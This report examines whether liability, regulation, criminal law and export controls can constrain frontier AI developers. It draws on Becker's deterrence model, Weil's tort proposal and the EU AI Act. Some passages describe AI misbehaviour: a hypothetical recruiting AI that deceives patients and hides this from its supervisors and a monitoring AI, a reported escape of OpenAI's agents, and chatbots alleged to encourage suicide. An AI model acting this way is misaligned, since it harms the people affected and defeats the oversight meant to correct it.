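# Can Law Constrain the Development of Transformative AI? Liability, Criminal Law, Surveillance and State Enforcement

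## What it takes for a law to change what AI developers do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. A few companies are trying to build it, and legislators, lawyers and economists disagree about whether law can influence how they do so, or stop them. They disagree partly about what the rules should require, but more about enforcement, meaning whether a given rule would change what a company does.

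US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills cover subjects as varied as faked videos, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape control, and only some of them affect the companies that build the most powerful systems.

### The companies and what they depend on

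A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One such model can write software, explain a blood test and draft a lease. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power, or compute, used by five American frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025 their fleets ranged from the equivalent of about 600,000 Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) at SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers because their models compete globally, even though they have less compute. Adding the six leading Chinese firms counted in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* brings the total to eleven, few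 enough for a regulator to identify easily.

Only these companies can afford the training run, a long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to fit an enormous body of text and other data. A training run needs chips, buildings full of them, skilled people and a great deal of money, and law can act on each of these.

The chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Curl and Rozenshtein report that the American company Nvidia holds 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Because chips are physical, officials can count them and sellers can withhold them, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it.

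AI developers depend on data centres, which are hard to hide. OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A government can therefore impose duties on cloud companies as well as on developers, and a cloud company can cut off a developer's access the same day.

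OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Most spending of this kind goes to work other than the training run that produces a finished model. Of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, Epoch AI attributes only about $500 million to the final training runs of released models, and the rest to experiments and other preparation. A law that applies only to final runs therefore misses most of development, and a competitor who learns which experiments worked can repeat the result at a fraction of the cost.

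Anthropic has few employees for a company its size. It had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of that year. In legal proceedings, these employees are potential witnesses, whistleblowers and, under some proposals, defendants.

### Governing development and governing use

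Law can govern how people use AI or how companies develop it. An Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring governs use, making employers who screen applicants with the software responsible for the result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) governs development. It addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models and places duties on the companies that make them.

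Governing how AI is used is easier than governing the models themselves because it resembles what agencies already do. If a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, its regulator has decades of experience with refused loans. In explaining why models are different, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) starts with their generality in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. Nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model in advance, so nobody can test it for each one. Governments do regulate electricity, another general-purpose technology, both at the source and in appliances, but engineers understand how electricity behaves better than they understand how frontier models behave.

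Lawmakers struggle to draft statutes against defects in frontier models that no one has seen yet. A programmer writes the rules of an aeroplane's autopilot, so investigators can trace a failure to a line of code. A frontier model's rules emerge from training, in hundreds of billions of steps that no one can yet read. Hadfield gives the example of a model that researchers trained further on insecure computer code. It learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began advising users with marital complaints to hire a hitman.

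Secrecy also makes AI developers hard to regulate. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but the most advanced models sit inside private companies, protected by trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements. Most of what governments know about them is what the companies have chosen to disclose. Hadfield calls this a problem of legibility, the political scientist James Scott's word for a state's ability to see what it governs. The United States registers cars, pesticides and medical devices, but has no register of frontier models.

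Some critics think governing development is a mistake even where it is possible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model, since the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and why. Curl and Rozenshtein accept much of this. A model that can discuss virology in detail may speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon, and restricting the model hinders both. They add that harms are rarely the same in every context. The argument for governing development depends on how bad those rare harms could be, and on whether some could occur inside the company, before the model has any users whose conduct a law on uses could govern.

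### Four legal tools

Civil liability lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever is responsible, usually for money. For example, a family whose new kettle sets fire to the kitchen can sue the manufacturer. Under the ordinary standard, negligence, the family must show that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the manufacturer must pay even if it took reasonable care. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one may lead manufacturers to make safer kettles.

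Regulation imposes duties, tests, reports or licences that apply whether or not anyone has come to harm. A restaurant must pass its hygiene inspection even if no customer has ever fallen ill. Lawyers call such rules *ex ante* ("from before").

Criminal law is the legal tool that can send people to prison. The state prosecutes conduct that it treats as a wrong against the public, so a cashier who pockets the day's takings can be convicted even after paying the money back. For most serious crimes, the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, so a cashier who miscounted has not committed theft.

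Export control requires a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners. A dealer in military night-vision goggles, for example, needs permission to post a pair abroad. The United States has applied these controls to advanced AI chips since late 2022 and has often changed its rules on which chips China may buy.

These tools depend on different people to act. A civil claim requires a victim with the means to sue, while a prosecution requires a prosecutor with enough evidence. Inspectors and licensing officers can step in before anything has gone wrong, if they have the staff and the powers to do so.

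### The enforcement chain

Ordinary enforcement, Curl and Rozenshtein write, requires an identifiable defendant within a jurisdiction whom a court can compel to pay damages or serve a sentence. They advise legislators to check, in addition, whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule and whether the penalty is enough to deter. Set out in order, the conditions form a chain of six links:

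1. A rule covers the conduct.
2. A court or agency has jurisdiction, that is, legal authority over the person or the place.
3. Somebody detects the breach.
4. Somebody can attribute it, with evidence, to a particular person or company.
5. The sanction exceeds what the offender gained.
6. The authority is willing to act.

Suppose a factory pays a contractor $100,000 a year to remove used solvent, and could save that money by dumping it in the river at night. The law forbids dumping, the local agency has full authority over the factory, the fine is ruinous, and the head of the agency is determined to enforce the law. But the agency samples the water on weekday mornings, after the river has carried the solvent away. The factory can pollute for years without being caught, and a fine ten times larger would not stop it.

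Even if the agency samples at night and finds solvent, the law depends on five other conditions, and the river can stay polluted if any one of them fails. Three factories may share the same outfall pipe, so that the agency cannot prove which of them is to blame. The factory responsible may be on the far bank, in another country. The solvent may be too new to appear in the statute's list of banned substances. The fine may be $20,000, which the factory pays every year as a running cost. Or the factory may employ half the town, and the mayor may have asked the agency to wait until after the election.

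Some rules are much easier to enforce than others. It is fairly simple to establish whether a crate of chips crossed a border, but far harder to establish whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that enforcement in the second case depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and find less. They also warn that an unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule, because it burdens those who obey it and gives everyone else the false impression that someone is monitoring compliance.

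### The deterrence condition

A chain that holds some of the time may still be enough. How often it has to hold depends on the size of the sanction, and the standard account of that trade-off comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, proposed that offenders choose much as everyone else does. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (its value to that person, averaged over what might happen) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. In his notation,

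EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the offender places on each outcome. Prison fits in too: its money equivalent is the earnings lost plus whatever the prisoner would have paid to stay free.

For a company that cares only about the average result in money, this reduces to something simpler. What it gains from the breach is the cost of compliance it avoids, C. What it expects to lose is the expected penalty, p × f. A rational actor therefore complies when

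C < p × f

Suppose that each of the five links other than the sanction has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that those before it have held. Then p, the chance that all five hold, is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. If the factory faces a fine of $300,000, its expected penalty is about $98,000, just under the $100,000 that honest disposal costs, so it pollutes. If the chance of detection alone rises from 80 to 90 percent, the expected penalty becomes about $111,000, and the factory pays the contractor instead. If any one of the five chances is zero, p is also zero, and no fine is large enough to deter the factory.

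In theory, a government can impose the same expected penalty through frequent small fines or rare enormous ones. The rare enormous ones seem cheaper, because catching offenders takes police, inspectors and judges, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, or dislike it, the best policy by this reasoning tends towards a tiny chance of a huge punishment.

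Raising penalties runs into two difficulties. The offender may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court could award, and raising the penalty beyond what the offender can pay adds no deterrence. Offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that mostly show this pattern, which in his model implies that criminals like risk. Curl and Rozenshtein cite later criminology that supports the same pattern, and conclude that money spent on monitoring may achieve more than higher statutory penalties. Becker's estimates, however, are for crimes such as burglary and car theft, and a corporation with a legal department may weigh its odds differently.

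### Five positions

Advocates of liability hold that developers will take more care if they must pay for the harm their systems cause, and that courts can set damages without having to predict what will go wrong. Those who favour regulation before harm reply that some harms are too large or too permanent to compensate, so inspection, testing and licensing must come first. Supporters of criminal penalties think that a rich company can treat any payment as a business expense, but that its executives would not treat prison that way. Proponents of an enforced halt want governments to ban the most advanced training, by international agreement if possible, until someone can show that it is safe. Sceptics believe that law cannot hold back frontier development, because secrecy, foreign rivals or governments that want the technology for themselves will always defeat it.

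## The case for legal liability

A company that trains a frontier model keeps the profit when the model works well, but strangers harmed by the model bear the loss unless someone makes the company pay. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge the cost to whoever creates it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes doing this through tort law, which covers civil liability for injuries. He argues that a developer who expected to pay for the harm it risks would take the precautions worth their cost, and would sometimes develop AI more slowly.

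Governments often tax externalities, and Weil thinks a tax suits climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, tracing the harm is easier than measuring the risk. Nobody can say how much danger one more training run adds, so a government would have no basis for setting the tax, but the victims of an AI accident can often identify the system and the company behind it.

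Weil also thinks developers understand their models better than any agency does. A regulator can require every company to adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliable. Once a company has complied with the rules, it has no legal reason to look for a better method unless it must also pay for whatever goes wrong.

### Why current law falls short

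Suppose an AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital buys from a fraudulent supplier, and forty patients fall ill. To prove negligence, the patients must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If the developer ran the same tests as its competitors, the patients may be unable to identify one because, according to Weil, reasonable care requires only well-established practices.

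Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports two more obstacles that Weil has described in other work, though Ramakrishnan disputes both. The first is that negligence concerns how carefully a company conducts an activity, so a developer that takes every available precaution may escape liability even if its model was too dangerous to release at all. The second is that the patients must prove that the missing precaution would have prevented their illness. If they blame too little testing, they must show that more testing would have revealed the flaw, which is difficult when nobody can trace how the model works.

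Even victims who can prove their case may collect very little, because the developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If a disaster would bankrupt a company, the company can expect to pay no more for one ten times larger.

Ben Gil Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. If someone used an AI system to spread a worse virus, no developer could pay for the damage. The victims would go largely uncompensated, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent the disaster. Weil adds that after a bad enough catastrophe, there may be no working courts in which to sue.

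### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Weil's remedy begins with strict liability, under which the hospital patients would have to prove only that the AI agent caused their illness. US courts already apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil also proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss to punish or deter. Courts would award them after a smaller accident that the company can afford to pay for, if the way the system failed suggests that it could easily have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for the catastrophic risk at that point because nobody could collect after a catastrophe.

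His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives and pressures others into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, at a cost of $100,000 each, so compensation comes to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have waited and done something far worse, and the jury finds that using it carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

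That sum matches the risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. A developer that puts the chance of that accident at one in five expects, before launch, to pay just $400 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the developer face the whole risk, the court has to divide the sum by the chance of the smaller accident.

An illustrative case shows how much this matters. A firm worth $200 billion is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $10 billion. The firm can pay at most $200 billion, so it expects to pay a thousandth of that, or $0.2 billion, and the other $9.8 billion falls on everyone else. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, H the harm, W the firm's worth, and q the chance of a smaller accident over which victims can sue. The punitive award A that closes the gap is

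A = p × (H − W) ÷ q

| Chance of a smaller accident (q) | Punitive award needed | Share of the firm's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $49 billion | 24.5% |
| 10% | $98 billion | 49% |
| 5% | $196 billion | 98% |
| 1% | $980 billion | 490% |

At 20 percent the firm could pay the award and survive, but at 5 percent the award would take nearly everything it owns. Below 4.9 percent the award would exceed the firm's worth, so the court could not collect it, just as it could not collect damages for the catastrophe.

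The proposal therefore depends on dangerous models causing smaller accidents fairly often, and on developers expecting them to. Weil concedes that his remedy works badly if such accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. His own example gives one reason to think they might be, since a system that kept hiding its deception until it could do more damage would give victims nothing to sue over in the meantime. The most dangerous models could then be the ones with the lowest q.

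### Whether courts could make such awards

In the drug-trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Judges worried about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment, have been reluctant to approve high multiples. Long-standing doctrine also reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil replies that some precedents do allow high multiples, and that his awards serve the purpose punitive damages have always had, to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little. The objection about multiples is harder to meet, because state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement but could not override a limit that federal judges find in the Constitution.

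Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the jury in the illustrative case thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the award at a q of 20 percent would fall from $49 billion to $4.9 billion. Weil answers that everyone who tries to reduce AI risk, including regulators, relies on some estimate of it. A jury has better information than a regulator because it makes its estimate after a particular system has failed in a particular way, and it hears experts from both sides. But two juries may reach very different estimates for the same model, whereas an agency can apply one estimate to every company.

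A developer might respond by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, it could train the recruiting system never to lie to patients without fixing whatever made the system willing to deceive its supervisors, which would leave the catastrophic risk in place. Weil accepts that this could happen. To avoid encouraging such superficial fixes, his framework would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. To apply that test, a court would need to know why the model misbehaved, and even the developer may not know that.

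Tort law cannot reach some harms, and Weil would leave those to other measures. He imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system injures someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury. American courts also cannot easily enforce their judgments abroad, and a developer may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers however much it stands to lose.

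### Insurance and shared liability

Legislators could also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Weil likes this because it gives someone more cautious than the developer a say in whether a model is released. The company would first have to persuade an insurer that the risk was acceptable, or investors to put up enough capital to cover it. It would then pay for the risk through its premiums, even if no accident happened.

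Insurers may be unable to cover catastrophic AI losses. Four advocacy groups are suing five frontier developers in California. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in that case, Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing of 10 November that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If so, requiring developers to insure against the full loss would amount to a ban on release, while requiring them to buy whatever cover is on sale would leave the public to bear the largest losses.

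The state could take on those losses as insurer of last resort. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does something like this for American nuclear power. It requires plant operators to buy insurance up to a limit and caps their liability there, so the public bears the risk of larger losses. Ramakrishnan and co-authors Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung suggested the Act as a possible model for AI.

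Weil objects that a cap removes the losses that developers most need to worry about. He takes no position on whether the Act was right for nuclear power, but points out that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. A government could restore some of the incentive by charging premiums that rise with the risk, but its officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities as Weil's juries.

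Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others would cover the rest. Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is, which a formula would estimate from factors such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already charge surviving insurers in a similar way when an insurance company fails.

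Friedman mainly hopes that developers would begin to police one another. A company that might have to pay for a rival's disaster has reason to demand audits, share safety tools and agree on minimum standards, whereas today it has reason to race. He would add an antitrust exemption if competitors needed one to make such agreements.

Making others pay for a firm's risks creates a moral hazard, because the firm may then take more of them. To limit this, Friedman would make the others pay only once the responsible firm has nothing left. He adds that moral hazard already exists, since a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes leaves its victims to bear the rest, and that rival developers are better placed than the public to object.

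The scheme would spread the loss among firms but cover only a small part of it. Five firms worth $200 billion each could together pay $1 trillion, a tenth of the harm in the illustrative case. The firm taking the risk would still expect to lose only its own $200 billion, so any extra caution would have to come from its rivals, who can see little of what happens inside its laboratory.

### Two model bills

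In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published two bills for state legislatures to adopt. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure such as a power grid. They could not argue in their defence that the model had acted on its own.

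Victims could recover the full sum from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the model, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. A company that released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts hospitals, app makers, cloud companies and universities that only use or host a model, and it voids contracts that pass the developer's liability on to them.

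The bill contains only part of Weil's remedy, omitting punitive damages for near misses and a duty to insure. It would not apply to his drug-trial example, in which 100 people fall ill and none die. It would make the most difference to disasters that cost more than $1 billion but less than the developer can pay. After a $10 trillion catastrophe, victims would have a clear right to compensation, but the developer would be unable to pay it.

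The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers smaller harms. It would class a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider whether a person could realistically have stopped it in time, how well the developer protected it from theft and misuse, and how thoroughly and independently the developer tested it. An off switch that nobody could use in practice would not protect the developer from liability. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

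### The defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks courts should keep negligence and improve it, largely because strict liability ignores benefits. In his example, a good answer about safe doses of a common medicine may be worth a great deal to a parent with a feverish child, but the developer earns only a subscription fee from it. If strict liability also made the developer pay whenever someone used such an answer for self-harm, the developer would train the model to refuse the question. Under negligence, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable.

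Weil responds that governments can subsidise beneficial AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model treats the parent's question, since the developer would keep the subsidy and still save money if the model refused to answer. Only a subsidy for particular answers would help, and he thinks legislators are unlikely to create one because running it would take a great deal of expertise.

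A legislature might confine strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that courts generally do not apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things rather than use them, and that an activity in common use does not qualify, so the rule would weaken as more companies built such models. The boundary is also hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid is plainly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders. To separate these cases, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as negligence law already requires.

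He also argues that negligence gives better incentives to a firm facing a disaster that would bankrupt it. If the disaster happens, the firm loses everything under strict liability however careful it was, but under negligence a careful firm may avoid liability. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and must choose how much to spend on safety. The table uses his figures and assumes that a court would excuse any firm that took at least the advanced measures. The firm's cost is its safety spending plus its expected damages.

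| Safety measures | Spending | Chance of disaster | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

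The firm picks its cheapest option, which is the basic measures under strict liability and the advanced ones under negligence. So negligence works better, and unlike Weil's punitive damages, it does not need a smaller accident to happen first. But society would gain most from the comprehensive measures, which the firm chooses under neither rule. If the court required them, the firm would go back to the basic measures and risk liability. The argument also assumes that a jury would excuse a careful company after a disaster of this size, and Ramakrishnan thinks the chance of that is at most small but meaningful under the rules he prefers.

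He disputes both obstacles that Weil finds in negligence law. Courts can treat the release of a product as negligent in itself. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way to prevent its model's dangerous behaviour would be inviting punitive damages. Courts have also relaxed the proof of causation where victims could not otherwise succeed. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled that if a careless act is wrongful because it makes a certain accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

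Ramakrishnan would still change the law in two ways. When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the victim's case should reach the jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Courts should also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harm. A consumer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent may have no negligence claim, because the law protects people mainly against physical injury.

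He is less sure about product liability. It applies only when a company sells or distributes something, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that escaped while the developer was using it internally. Ordinary negligence covers both, and much of the danger in frontier development may arise before release.

### The chatbot suits

Lawsuits over chatbots are the main test so far of how American courts apply these rules to frontier models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025 and held that the chatbot was a product. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits, so no jury decided whether they were liable. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. A California judge ruled in 2023 that social media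 platforms are not, but let the negligence claims against them continue.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns another teenager's suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a model ahead of Google. OpenAI responds that it tested thoroughly and built in safeguards, and that the boy was already mentally ill. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies argue that they took reasonable care, as defendants in negligence cases usually do.

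By October 2026 the number of suits had grown sharply. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 new complaints against the company in two days. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) brought several of the private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of the earlier private cases in a single coordinated proceeding.

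A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. Whether developers owe a duty of care to the victims of someone else's crime matters even more for catastrophic harm, such as an attack with an AI-assisted bioweapon. If courts decide that they owe no such duty, the victims will not be able to win a negligence claim, however careless the developer was.

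Most of these suits involve a known victim and a loss that a rich company can easily pay, and tort law works best under those conditions. They are a much weaker test of Weil's proposal, because a chatbot's conversation with a depressed teenager reveals little about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks more like the kind of warning he had in mind, but the advocacy groups that cite it in their California complaint are asking for an injunction to change the companies' conduct, not for damages.

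### Liability as a reason not to look

If a company tests its model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a future plaintiff can use the test results to help show that the model caused the harm. The results also show that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. A company that never ran the test has less evidence to hand over. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability discourages developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive, but regulators can order them to test and report. American developers of frontier models face much weaker requirements, and they are also the main source of knowledge about what those models can do.

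Strict liability makes part of this problem worse. Ramakrishnan compares a developer that runs its model on its own servers, where it can record what users do, with one that publishes the model for anyone to download. After a cyberattack, victims will find it much harder to prove that the attacker used the downloaded model. Both strict liability and negligence therefore favor publishing the model, the riskier kind of release, but under negligence the developer still has to worry that a jury will find the release itself unreasonable.

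He bases this on incentives and on the history of lawsuits over toxic substances, and offers no data on how AI companies have behaved. Some of his own examples suggest the opposite. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic held back a model in April because of its hacking ability. Both companies published damaging information even though they could be sued, but outsiders can't know which tests they decided not to run.

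Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer learns that its model has caused more harm than it can pay for, and the trial is two years away. The developer will probably go bankrupt unless it makes an enormous profit first, so its best chance may be to rush out a more powerful model. If that fails, a second disaster would cost it nothing extra, because it already couldn't pay for the first.

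Legislatures could counter some of these incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and had not looked for the problem or reported it, or had never hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire them could be personally liable. The Future of Life Institute's six-year record-keeping rule has a similar aim, since a developer that cannot produce its test results may lose its case for that reason.

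Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that direct regulation might be premature. But he now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate the risks they create, with independent experts or officials checking their work before anyone is hurt.

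## The case for rules and inspection before harm occurs

Supporters of regulating AI before it causes harm argue that some damage could be permanent, and that the public may not foresee it because developers hold most of the evidence.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Governments have usually written safety rules after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and reformed banking after the financial crisis had pushed unemployment to 10 percent. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think this approach may fail with AI. A system that outperformed people at everything might leave nobody able to write better rules afterward.

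Less extreme accidents can also be permanent. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, strangers can copy them within hours. If a court later orders the company to delete the weights, those copies will remain.

Supervisors of banks and other regulated businesses often review conduct afterwards and order corrections. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this approach does little to manage the risk from AI agents, because they choose their own way of reaching a goal and act quickly, without waiting for approval.

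Acting early means acting on limited evidence. A precaution may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to prevent the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dilemma. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047. The report answers that evidence includes tests, simulations and reasoning as well as past harm; for example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

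One of the warnings they cited has since come true. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and 14 months later it reported that one of them could. A legislature that began drafting a law only then would have been too late to cover that model's release. The evidence on other dangers, including loss of control, was weaker, and when the California report appeared, experts disagreed about whether they were months or decades away. The report advises legislators to ask how much danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools, such as search engines.

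### What the developer knows

A regulator with a right of access could learn things that outsiders cannot. Anyone can ask a chatbot questions about suicide and record its answers, but Hadfield points out that this does not show how often real users ask such questions, which filters shaped the answers, or whether the company changed the model afterwards. Academics cannot afford to train their own version to study.

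Some companies have also discouraged outside research on their products. Bommasani and colleagues report that AI developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. The California report cites tobacco companies that suppressed independent research and oil companies that documented climate risks internally while misrepresenting them in public. It does not attribute the same motives to AI developers, but it concludes that independent parties should check their claims about their products.

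A legal duty to test would also counter the incentive not to look for dangers, which Ramakrishnan found in liability.

Even full access to the developer leaves gaps in information. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, and that customers don't know the likely failures. Accident reports can fill some of these gaps, as they do in aviation. But reporting schemes miss a great deal even when they are compulsory. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines.

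### The laws in force

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The Act imposes heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks on its safeguards), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. *Article 55*, which contains most of these duties,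 has not changed since the EU adopted the Act. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, and can fine a company solely for refusing, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

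If the Commission's AI Office suspects that a new model can plan attacks on power grids, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate it and require access through its programming interface or source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can request safeguards and, where necessary, request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. The company can offer commitments instead, which the Commission may make binding.

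The AI Office starts with discussion and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office has held a year of technical talks with developers and intends to continue them.

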